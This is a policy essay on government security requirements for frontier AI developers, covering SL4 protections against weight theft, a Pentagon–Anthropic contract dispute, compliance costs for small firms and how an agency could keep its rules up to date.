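Government help with security carries a serious risk of giving the state too much control over AI. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over safety limits in the company's government contracts. The defence secretary moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work, although the NSA kept working with it. A developer whose best model sat in a government-owned data centre would find it harder to refuse the government's demands in a dispute like this. Government teams that practise stealing weights would also learn how to take a model without the company's consent. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

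This is a better argument against moving models into government buildings than against an SL4 rule for a company's own sites. Inspectors who check locks, networks and access lists don't need to decide what a model may say or who may buy it. The legal limits Anthropic suggests for blocking unsafe models would also suit security rules. The agency would have to go to court, act only on listed violations and treat comparable models alike. VandeHei reports that the government can already hold back models in secret. If so, a public law with a right of appeal might protect companies better than they are protected now.

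Smaller firms worry about cost instead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) also notes opposition from some competitors. Sacks is right that fixed costs are harder for smaller firms to afford. A 100-person security team at $1 million per person would cost a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and the full cost of SL4, by a rough estimate, would be twice that company's revenue.

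Most small companies would never need SL4, because a thief could download something as good as their models. A small company that builds a model able to automate research is a harder case. Exempting it would leave a state an easy target, and the thresholds in Anthropic's framework might exempt it. A better rule would depend on what a model can do. Nevo's public sites would help most with such a rule, since a small developer could rent space in one instead of building its own.

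Detailed rules can also go out of date, and legislatures change laws far more slowly than companies change their policies. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of a company's compliance effort can go to things that matter little, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. But RAND defines its security levels by the attackers each should withstand, so a law could require protection against routine operations by leading state services and leave the list of safeguards to an agency that updates it every year. The requirements would then become stricter as attackers improved, without a new vote.

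The agency could revise rules on passwords or monitoring every year, but not rules on chips and buildings, which developers have to order years ahead. It would have to settle those rules early and accept that some will turn out to be wrong.
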